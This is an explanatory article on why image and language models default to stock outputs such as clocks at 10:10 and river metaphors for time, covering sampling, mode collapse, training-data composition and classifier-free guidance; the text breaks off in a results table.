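# Why generative models fall back on stock images and stock phrases

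## What a default is and how it differs from a failure to follow the prompt

Generative models are programs that produce text or pictures in response to a written request, called the prompt. No prompt specifies every feature of the output. Someone who asks for a picture of a watch seldom says what time it should show, but the hands have to point somewhere. A model's default is what it produces when the prompt leaves such a feature open. The default is often a canonical exemplar, the conventional version of a thing that dominates pictures or descriptions of it.

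Clocks are the best-known case. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for three clocks in a row without naming a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10, the time watch advertisements have used for decades. Language models similarly fall back on "time is a river". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from fifteen models, and 80.5% included a river. In advertising copy, different models can even use the same wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked for a short description of a line of slim, boldly designed iPhone cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, 2024 models from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

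None of these outputs is wrong. A watch showing 10:10 is a good answer to a request for a watch. If the prompt asks for 2:35 and the watch still shows 10:10, the output contradicts an explicit request, which makes it a prompt-following failure. The picture may be the same in both cases, so telling a default from a failure requires looking at the prompt, and usually at many outputs rather than one.

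### Outputs as draws from a distribution

For a given prompt x, a generative model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible outputs y. It answers each request by sampling, or drawing one output at random from that distribution. The mode is the most probable output or, more loosely, any peak of the distribution. If river metaphors have 80% of the probability, about eight out of ten people who send the same prompt will get one, and none of the ten can tell from a single answer whether it is common or rare.

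A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each draw depends on the text so far, an early one can determine much of what follows. For example, the word drawn after "Time is a" more or less fixes the metaphor.

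Users and developers can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. If a model assigns 0.80 to "river", 0.15 to "thief" and 0.05 to "weaver" after "Time is a", then T = 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01, while T = 2 changes them to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time. High temperatures also raise the probability of every unsuitable token, and Jiang and colleagues note that the text tends to become incoherent. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "weaver" is excluded because "river" and "thief" already add up to 0.95. A measured default therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

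Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a network receives captioned pictures with noise added and learns to estimate that noise, using the caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, using the network's estimate and the prompt. A different starting noise gives a different picture. These models don't provide a list of word probabilities, so anyone who wants to know how likely a model is to draw a clock showing 10:10 has to generate a batch of clocks and count.

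A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and Fortier, Chen and West (2026) describe a common sequence for it in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Next, preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. It can adjust the model directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or through a reward model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Finally, reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a program can verify as correct.

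RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, a term weighted by β that lowers the reward as the model departs from a reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that if training maximises only reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several that tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a large β prevents this loss of variety but also keeps the model close to the reference model, which fits those preferences less well.

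### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Complaints about stock images and phrases tend to combine three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that a model has a strong default, that it keeps the default when the prompt asks for something else, and that different models have the same default.

A strong default shows up in repeated samples from one prompt that leaves the feature open. One picture of a watch set to 10:10 is almost no evidence of a default, but fifty pictures from the same prompt give a usable estimate of its strength. Showing that a default is *too* strong requires a comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide the probability that two of a model's answers coincide by the same probability for human answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one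 another, and a ratio below 1 means that it repeats itself less, which they call over-dispersion. On survey questions, three of the four small models they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming tasks, where they compared the structure of the programs, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so excessive repetition was not universal even in this small group.

There is no such ratio for the river. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that the metaphor goes back to Heraclitus and is among people's most dominant metaphors, so a set of model answers that often uses it could either distort or accurately reflect how people write. They tried to collect a few human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

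Steerability is how reliably an explicit instruction moves a model away from its default. Testing it requires pairs of prompts that are identical except that one specifies the feature. The requested value must differ from the default, because a model that draws every clock at 10:10 would pass a test that asks for 10:10. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) applied this principle to cultural values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* Each question in their test offered two actions that expressed opposite values, and they counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. They illustrate the distinction between a default and steerability with a recipe assistant, which may suggest a dish with meat or dairy by default as long as it switches once it learns that the user is vegan.

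A model with a strong default can still follow the prompt, and a model that fails to follow the prompt may have only a weak default. With no time in the prompt, Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 clock dials at 10:10, yet it got all nine images right once Cazzaniga wrote the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 put only 6 of 27 dials at 10:10 but got none of the nine images right when the times were given in digits, so its default is unlikely to explain its failures. A test of steerability should therefore record what the wrong outputs look like. Across the 20 current models in the digits condition, 25% of dials showed 10:10 and another 32% missed the requested time in some other way, so a return to the default accounted for less than half of the misses.

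Failures also differ in their cause. A model may be unable to tell which output fits the instruction, or it may be able to tell and still return the other one. Dierking and colleagues distinguish these causes with a recognition test, in which they show the model the same two answers and ask which one expresses the requested value.

To show that models share a default, researchers need samples from several models on the same prompt. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, both have very strong defaults but they share nothing. Two models that use the same forty metaphors in the same proportions share their outputs, though neither has a strong default. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each question from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar and counted the models they came from. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if the models'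 outputs were completely separate, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model had produced an answer. Without a figure for 25 genuinely different writers, it is hard to say how much sharing an average of 8 represents. The count also doesn't show what causes the sharing. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible explanations, but they tested neither.

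### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

The usual name for a narrow range of outputs is mode collapse, a term from research on an older kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, the discriminator estimates whether a picture is real, and training rewards the generator for pictures that pass. If one picture is more likely to pass than any other, the generator does best by producing it for every random input. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of this and called it "the Helvetica scenario". *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the later name refers to a generator reproducing only some of the many modes in its data. Total collapse was rare in practice, but partial collapse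 was common according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). For example, a set of images might show the same dog from different angles.

GAN researchers could sometimes count the modes exactly. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) combined handwritten digits in threes to make a dataset with 1,000 modes. In the hardest setting they report, an ordinary GAN reached about 31 modes on average, while a version whose training looked ten discriminator updates ahead reached about 327. They wrote that dropping modes generally makes samples look better because the most typical material remains.

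The term "mode collapse" reached language models around 2022. Korbak and colleagues wrote of "distribution collapse" in their analysis of reward maximisation. In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* applied the GAN term to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with much more uniform outputs than its base model. The post's original title wrongly named RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defines the phenomenon as a rise in confidence and a fall in entropy. It reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and it found cases where RLHF models had more varied outputs than base models. Evidently, one cannot tell from uniform output which kind of training produced it.

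The meaning of "mode collapse" has loosened. A language model has no agreed list of modes, so current authors measure the loss in different ways. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the lost alternatives are responses as valid as the surviving ones, whereas Skobelev and colleagues compare outputs with a target population. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* extends the term to a recognisable house style such as "the Midjourney look". In all these uses, a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many that would be acceptable. That describes the model's default, and a collapsed model may still do exactly what the prompt asks.

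*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the degradation of generative models as developers train each new generation on more and more machine-made data. This differs from mode collapse, though researchers do not always separate the two terms. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in use, and one of them, the loss or blurring of modes in the real data, is sometimes called mode collapse.

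### Measuring variety

Counting different outputs requires first deciding which outputs are the same. Ten river metaphors in ten wordings are different strings that express the same idea. Once the outputs are grouped, with shares p₁, p₂, …, the simplest measure is the share of the most common group. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, takes all the shares into account. It is zero when every output is the same and grows as outputs spread out. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret. It is called the effective number of outputs, and it equals the number of equally common outputs that would have the same entropy.

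Researchers usually measure semantic diversity, how much a set of outputs differs in meaning, without sorting the outputs into groups. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Embeddings of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Averaging this cosine over all pairs gives the mean pairwise similarity.

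In an invented example, two sets each contain ten metaphors for time. Set A has five rivers and five thieves. Set B has seven rivers, one thief, one weaver and one candle. The similarity between two metaphors is 0.9 if they use the same image and 0.7 if they use different images.

| Measure | Set A (5, 5) | Set B (7, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common output | 50% | 70% |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.94 |
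| Effective number of outputs | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For set B the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, so the effective number is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. Of the 45 pairs in that set, 21 match and 24 do not, which gives an average similarity of (21 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.7) / 45 = 0.79. Set A has 20 matching pairs and almost the same similarity score. B is therefore narrower than A by top share but more varied by effective number. The top share is the better measure of how likely the river is to come up again, while the effective number or the full list is needed to see whether rarer ideas survive.

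Real data produce the same ambiguity. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 1.86. The river accounted for 85.1% of these answers, and the rest were split among small groups, but two metaphors of similar size would give about the same number.

Similarity scores also need a reference point. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same question had a mean similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. Random pairs score low because they mostly answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-question pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are more similar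 than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

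## How advertising conventions come to dominate training data

### Why watches show 10:10

Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) report in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* that watch advertisers in the 1920s and 1930s almost always set the hands at 8:20, and that 10:10 became common in the 1950s. Both settings are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo visible, but the hands point up at 10:10, like the corners of a smile, and droop at 8:20.

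Karim and colleagues tested whether the resemblance of 10:10 to a smile affects buyers. They photographed twenty watches at 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30, the neutral setting, and showed all 60 pictures in random order to 46 people, who rated their pleasure on a five-step scale of pictograms and their intention to buy from −10 to +10. Watches at 10:10 gave more pleasure than watches at either other time, and watches at 8:20 gave no less pleasure than those at 11:30. The intention to buy was also higher at 10:10 than at 11:30, but the difference from 8:20 just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). On average people did not want to buy any of the watches, so 10:10 only made them less reluctant. No participant noticed that the watches showed just three times. In a second experiment, 23 people compared watches with drawings of faces and rated 10:10 as strongly resembling a smile and 8:20 a sad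 face.

Karim and colleagues mention another possible explanation besides the smile, which is that people may like any shape that points upwards, such as a thumbs-up. Familiarity could also contribute, since the participants had presumably seen more watches at 10:10 than at 8:20, and the paper cites earlier work in which repeated exposure alone created a preference. A 2017 experiment also cannot show why advertisers changed their habit in the 1950s. For training data, though, the reason matters less than the fact that an industry has posed its products the same way for about seventy years.

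### What web image datasets contain

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. The best-documented large collection of such pairs is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. LAION's software searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud. It kept a pair if CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, rated the match highly enough. This produced 5.86 billion pairs, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on subsets of them.

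*Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, traces nearly 155 million of LAION-5B's image-caption pairs, about one in forty, to Pinterest, where users collect and share images. Another 140 million, or 2.4%, came from Shopify, which hosts online shops. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 web domains supplied about 36% of the images in a subset of about 1.2 billion pairs with English captions. Most of these domains were shops, stock-photo agencies such as Getty Images, or web hosts such as WordPress. These figures don't give a total for commercial pictures, since a product photo can also sit on Pinterest or on a shop's WordPress page. Another 1.27 billion pairs in LAION-5B, more than a fifth, have captions in no identifiable language, and according to *LAION-5B* (2022), the images in a random sample of them often showed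 products or places.

The captions are commercial as well. Buschek and Thorp point out that Shopify merchants often write alt text to rank well in search engines, so a picture of sunglasses may be captioned with the product and brand names rather than a description. Filtering by CLIP score does not remove such text. *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined the 30,000 Finnish image-caption pairs with the highest scores and found that most captions without a final full stop were short advertisements.

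Shop photographs also have a recognisable look. *Let's Go Shopping (LGS)* (2024) collected 15 million captioned pictures from shopping sites and found that they focus on the object in the foreground and have simpler backgrounds than pictures in general datasets. Training on these pictures helped image generators imitate the e-commerce style.

Figures this detailed are hard to find for newer data. Buschek and Thorp describe a successor, CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs, but give no shares by website. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have become cautious about disclosure. The 2024 documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered public data. The percentages above therefore describe the training data of image models in use around 2022, and the proportions for models of late 2026 may be quite different.

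### Filtering by a predicted aesthetic score

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. LAION built an aesthetics predictor, a small neural network that takes CLIP's numerical summary of a picture and estimates how people would rate it from 1 to 10. A cut-off of 4.5 leaves about 1.2 billion of LAION-5B's English-captioned images, and raising it to 6.5 leaves about 625,000.

Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind this predictor and found that about 60% of the rated pictures came from a website for photography competitions. Another 34% were AI-generated images, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for these. The remaining 6% were pictures of logos, rated by 18 volunteers. The researchers who compiled the competition data had found that photographs on which voters disagreed tended to be unconventional. The predictor learns only from average ratings,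 so a photograph that half the voters love and half dislike gets the same middling score as one that leaves everybody indifferent, and a high cut-off removes both.

With a strict cut-off, the filter would probably reject a plain product shot of a watch. For the audit, Taylor and colleagues looked at 97 randomly chosen pictures from LAION's data and two art collections. All 27 with scores of 6.5 or more showed landscapes, cities or people. Of the 40 with scores below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects.

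However, professional photographs may well be over-represented among the watch pictures that pass the filter. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted 39 million images by aesthetic score and describes the high scorers as artistic or professional-looking and the low scorers as unappealing, with too much text and little colour. Studio photographs of watches usually show 10:10, while snapshots show whatever time it happened to be. The filter might therefore reduce the number of watch pictures and still raise the share showing 10:10, but neither study looked at watches separately.

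Filtering can also make a model much worse at a particular skill. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two training runs, one of which used an additional heuristic filter. With that filter, the score for drawing legible text was 0.12 instead of 0.52, and the generated pictures matched real ones less closely at all 32 checkpoints. The developers dropped the filter to keep their data broad.

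### Why captions make the default stronger

People seldom write down what a reader would assume, a tendency called reporting bias. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) estimated this bias from 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled everything visible. The pictures averaged about 8 main objects, and a typical caption named 2.7 of them.

Captions omit some kinds of information much more often than others. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION's English captions for keywords, then checked samples of 100 by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimate that about 0.1% of captions state where one thing is relative to another, 1.7% give a number of objects and 0.1% say that something is absent. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%. In their tests, models that read images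 did badly on these kinds of information, and larger models and datasets did not solve the problem. Telling annotators what to mention did help. Kamath and colleagues did not count captions that name the time on a clock or test image generators, but a watch's time is the kind of detail that a caption writer leaves out.

Omissions in what people write do not always harm models. Kamath and colleagues note that people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", yet models handle the colours well because a colour looks much the same from one object to another. Clock times are harder to put together from parts because the same number can set either hand. The "10" in 10:20 places the short hand a little past the 10, while the "10" in 6:10 places the long hand on the 2.

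Suppose a dataset has 1,000 captioned photographs of watches, and 900 of the photographs show 10:10. Only 20 captions correctly give the time on the dial, and another 30 include an unrelated time, such as a shop's opening hours.

| Caption | Photographs | Watches at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no time | 950 | 868 |
| Correctly says 10:10 | 5 | 5 |
| Correctly names another time | 15 | 0 |
| Contains an unrelated time | 30 | 27 |

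A model that reproduced these data perfectly would draw 10:10 for 868 out of 950 prompts that mention a watch but no time, or 91%. It would associate the word "watch" with 10:10 because so few examples show a watch at any other time. If someone asks for a watch at 2:35, the closest examples are the 45 captions that contain a time other than 10:10, but 27 of the 45 photographs show 10:10 anyway. A model that cannot tell opening hours from a description of the dial would therefore return 10:10 for 60% of such requests. The 15 helpful captions cover at most 15 of the 719 other settings on a twelve-hour dial, so 2:35 is probably not among them, and the model would have to infer it from other times.

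The example also shows that the default depends mainly on the mix of pictures, while steerability depends on the captions too. Photographing the 1,000 watches at evenly spread times would remove the default even if no caption named a time, but the model would still not learn what "2:35" means. If every caption gave the correct time, the model would learn what the words mean, but 900 of the pictures would still show the same time.

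### Advertising copy in text data

A language model trains on advertising copy itself, so it learns the conventions directly rather than through captions. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the web consists of such copy. They took 200 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl text and trained a classifier to sort the pages into 24 formats.

| Format | Share of the corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
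|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "About" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The spam category includes pages stuffed with keywords for search engines. Together, the first four formats make up 18.8% of the corpus, about ten times the share of stories, poems and song lyrics. Not all of this is sales language, since the product category also includes university course descriptions, but blogs and reviews can advertise things too.

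The last two columns show the data after keeping only the documents that a quality filter scores highest. FineWeb-Edu scores educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both cut product pages sharply, so the frequency of advertising phrases on the raw web does not by itself explain why language models use them so often. Even at 2.8%, a trillion-token dataset would still contain 28 billion tokens of product pages. A filter that selects text resembling a chatbot's may also bring in the chatbot's stock phrases, though Wettig and colleagues measured formats rather than wording.

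The more often people copy a text, the larger its share of the training data. If 400 shops paste in a manufacturer's description of a phone case and 100 customers write their own, the manufacturer's text accounts for 80% of the examples. Removing duplicates reduces the 400 copies to one. But software that compares whole documents or long passages will not catch stock phrases, which are short and which copywriters reuse in otherwise different descriptions. In the data that Wettig and colleagues used, rule-based cleaning and deduplication together reduced 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The cleaning also removed junk, so the reduction is only an upper limit on the amount of duplicated text.

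### How frequency affects what models can draw

The effect of frequency on performance has been studied longer and tested more thoroughly than the origin of any particular default. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often concepts occur in training data with how well models handle them. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 improved performance about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. It held after controlling for similarity between training and test data, and it also held when the training data was wholly synthetic. For image generators, however, the main results measure performance by a predicted aesthetic score, so they show that pictures of common things look better, not that they match the prompt more accurately.

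A watch at 2:35 is a rare combination of familiar parts, so single concepts are also the wrong unit for studying it. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures combinations with pointwise mutual information, PMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance. A pair can have a low PMI even if both words are common. The method uses the words in captions as a proxy for what the pictures show, which fails for clocks because captions almost never pair "watch" with "10:10", even if the hands are in that position in nearly every photograph. The strongest association in the pictures would therefore hardly register.

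Two 2026 papers treat rare combinations as a central weakness of diffusion models. *RADIANCE* describes "prior dominance", in which the usual look of a common object suppresses an unusual attribute. A model asked for a thorny dolphin may draw an ordinary dolphin, even if it can draw thorns on their own. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* gives the same explanation for failures on prompts such as "a toad cheerleading". Both papers use this explanation to motivate new ways of generating images. Measuring the effect directly would require varying how often the combination appears in the training data while keeping everything else the same.

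Experiments with clocks come closer to this, though most concern reading clocks rather than drawing them. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models answer "10:10" whatever a clock shows. GPT-5 did so for more than 20% of photographs of real clocks, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 23.73%. After reinforcement learning on synthetic images that included clocks with evenly distributed times, the Qwen model's share fell to 3.39%. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on part of a synthetic dataset that covered every possible time, and the model could then read unseen clocks from the same dataset. These results fit the idea that the original data contained too few clocks showing other times. But the training also taught the models to read clocks in general, and a model that can read the hands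 is less likely to guess. Isolating the effect of balance would require a control model trained on the same number of synthetic clocks, most of them showing 10:10.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement in drawing clocks. Four older generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, placed both hands within 6° of the requested time (one minute for the minute hand) in fewer than 1% of pictures. The researchers rendered clocks covering the full twelve hours, used another generator to turn them into realistic pictures in 12 styles, and adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the results. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on the method used to read the clocks. The improvement cannot be credited to the balanced pictures alone, because the researchers also gave the model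 the exact angles of the hands in a special numerical form, guided its attention to each hand during training and penalised it for swapping the two.

### Testing the advertising explanation

The idea that image models set clocks to 10:10 because watch advertisements do is widely accepted but largely untested. Digital Camera World's *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* traces the default to watch photography. *A Cognitive-Inspired Algorithm for Mitigating Temporal Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Watch Images* (Mohammed, Safar and Agha, 2026) states as fact that 10:10 has dominated training sets. Cazzaniga more cautiously calls the origin in training data a plausible hypothesis that the clock experiment does not test.

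Studying finished models' outputs cannot show whether the 10:10 default came from advertisements, because synthetic training images made by an earlier model or a later stage of training could produce the same pictures. The default also varies between models. Among the 32 older models in Cazzaniga's study, twelve put all nine dials at 10:10 and three put none there. Differences in training data might explain this variation, but if the models all learned from much the same web photographs, something else must have changed the strength of the default.

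A first direct test would be to find the clocks and watches in an open dataset, read the time on each dial and tabulate the results by website and caption. Across all 52 models, 72% of the dials in Cazzaniga's pictures showed 10:10 when the prompt named no time. If about 72% of the dials in the training photographs also showed 10:10, the models could simply be reproducing their data. A figure of 30% would mean that something after data collection was amplifying the convention.

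The tools for such a count exist. *It's About Time* (2021) introduced an automatic reader for clocks in ordinary photographs. A general-purpose model would be a poor substitute if it tends to answer "10:10" itself. Getting the data is harder. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a public search engine for the captions and sources of 12 million LAION images, but the search engine went offline in 2023. LAION later withdrew LAION-5B after researchers found images of child sexual abuse in it. The dataset's aesthetic subsets contain only links to images, and links stop working over time.

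Counting the times shown in training photographs of watches would show only that the data and the outputs agree. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train two copies of one generator on the same number of watch photographs with the same captions. One copy's photographs would show the natural mix of times, and the other's would show times spread evenly. The researchers would then prompt both copies for a watch and compare the results. No published study appears to have done either.

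## How guidance and aesthetic tuning narrow image generators

Several things can make a generator draw clocks at 10:10 more often than they appear that way in its training photographs. Classifier-free guidance, a sampling method, exaggerates the difference between what a diffusion model predicts with the prompt and without it. Developers also tune trained generators towards pictures that score highly with people, or with software that predicts people's ratings. Many products run a distilled generator, which makes a picture in a handful of steps rather than dozens and can lose variety.

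### The guidance rule and its ideal target

Lowering the temperature makes a language model's output safer and less varied. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, looked for an equivalent for diffusion models, where simply reducing the noise during sampling gives blurry pictures. An earlier method had used a separate image classifier to steer each step, and theirs does without one. During training, the software deletes the label or caption from a random share of the examples (10% and 20% worked about equally well, 50% worse), so one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the software combines the two estimates:

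ε_guided = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the current noisy picture, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance strength. At w = 1 the two estimates without the prompt cancel out, and the model samples normally. A larger w overshoots. If the network estimates the noise at one point in the picture as 0.3 without the prompt and 0.4 with it, w = 3 gives 0.6. (Ho and Salimans start their scale at zero, so their values are lower by one.)

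The noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of the noisy picture. Adding two slopes with weights w and 1 − w corresponds to multiplying two probabilities raised to those powers, so the ideal target of guidance is

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x | c)^w p(x)^(1−w)

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^w. Here p(c | x) is the probability that someone who saw only the picture would guess the prompt, and setting w = 3 cubes it. Guidance therefore favours pictures that are unlikely to have any other caption.

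Suppose one pose is 70% likely and another 30% likely with a prompt, and each is 50% likely without it. If all pictures with the same pose are interchangeable, w = 3 gives the first pose a weight of 0.7³ × 0.5⁻² = 1.372 and the second 0.3³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.108. The first pose's share is then 1.372 / 1.480, or about 93%. The table shows how this result depends on the first pose's share without the prompt.

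| Guidance w | 50% without the prompt | 70% without the prompt | 80% without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% | 44% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 21% |

In the middle column, the prompt makes no difference to the pose, so guidance doesn't change its share. In the last column, the pose is common but the prompt makes it less common, and strong guidance reduces it to a minority. Ideal guidance amplifies the features associated with the prompt, which are not always the most common ones.

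For watches, this means that guidance should raise the share of 10:10 only if images with "watch" in the caption show that time more often than images of watches in general. This is plausible, because a shop's photograph of a watch probably has the word in its caption, while the caption of a snapshot of someone wearing a watch is more likely to be about the person. But it is a guess, and if it is wrong, ideal guidance would leave 10:10 exactly as common as before.

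The same property helps generators follow instructions. If a prompt for a clock showing 2:35 makes that time even slightly more likely than it would be without one, guidance strengthens the effect. Guidance can't help if the network has never connected "2:35" with a position of the clock's hands, because its estimates with and without the prompt then don't differ in that respect.

### Why real samplers miss the target

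Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two standard samplers produces the ideal distribution when it uses guidance. They instead describe guidance as alternating between removing noise and sharpening the picture towards the prompt.

The mismatch arises because the sampler applies the rule to noisy pictures, whereas the target is defined on finished ones. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the difference. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become either of two finished pictures, and a viewer would guess the prompt from one with probability 0.2 and from the other with probability 0.8. For w = 2, the target weights the noisy picture by the average of the squares, (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34. The sampler uses the square of the average, 0.5² = 0.25, so it gives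 such pictures too little weight.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out exactly what a guided sampler produces in a simplified case. They represent the pictures for a prompt as several separate clusters and unprompted pictures as one broad cloud, because generators draw less distinct pictures without a prompt. In this model, guidance pushes each cluster away from the centre of the cloud, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also concentrates the results around the picture the sampler would produce from zero noise. The two effects partly offset each other. In a one-dimensional example with clusters at −3 and 3, the first effect alone would move them to −9 and 9 at guidance strength w = 3, and the second tilts both back towards the middle. Neither cluster disappears at any guidance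 strength.

A guided picture may therefore be a caricature rather than an average example. Pfrommer and colleagues also cite a proof that, in some simple cases, strong guidance moves results to the edge of the range that fits the prompt rather than to the most probable part of that range.

They tested the second effect on FLUX.2 Klein, an open image generator. They began with 54 prompts that left a two-way choice open, such as whether an animal faces left or right, and kept the 29 for which the rarer option appeared in at least 15% of unguided pictures. They generated 512 pictures per prompt at each of five guidance strengths from 1 to 12, reusing the same set of starting noise at each strength. To find the predicted centre, they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise, which gave conventional, centred compositions. As guidance increased, more pictures showed the same option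 as the centre picture, though some variety remained even at 12. The main graph includes only the five prompts with the largest increases, so it doesn't show the typical size of the effect.

This result qualifies the middle column of the table. A prompt for an animal presumably has no connection with facing left, so ideal guidance should leave both directions equally likely, but a real sampler can drift towards one of them. Guidance could also make watches showing 10:10 more common in this way, even if the word "watch" isn't especially associated with that time.

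### How much variety guidance costs

Ho and Salimans drew 50,000 pictures at each guidance strength with models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by subject, and reported two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises each picture confidently and the whole set covers many subjects. These are the results for 64×64-pixel pictures from a model trained with 10% of the labels dropped.

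| Guidance w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 260.2 |

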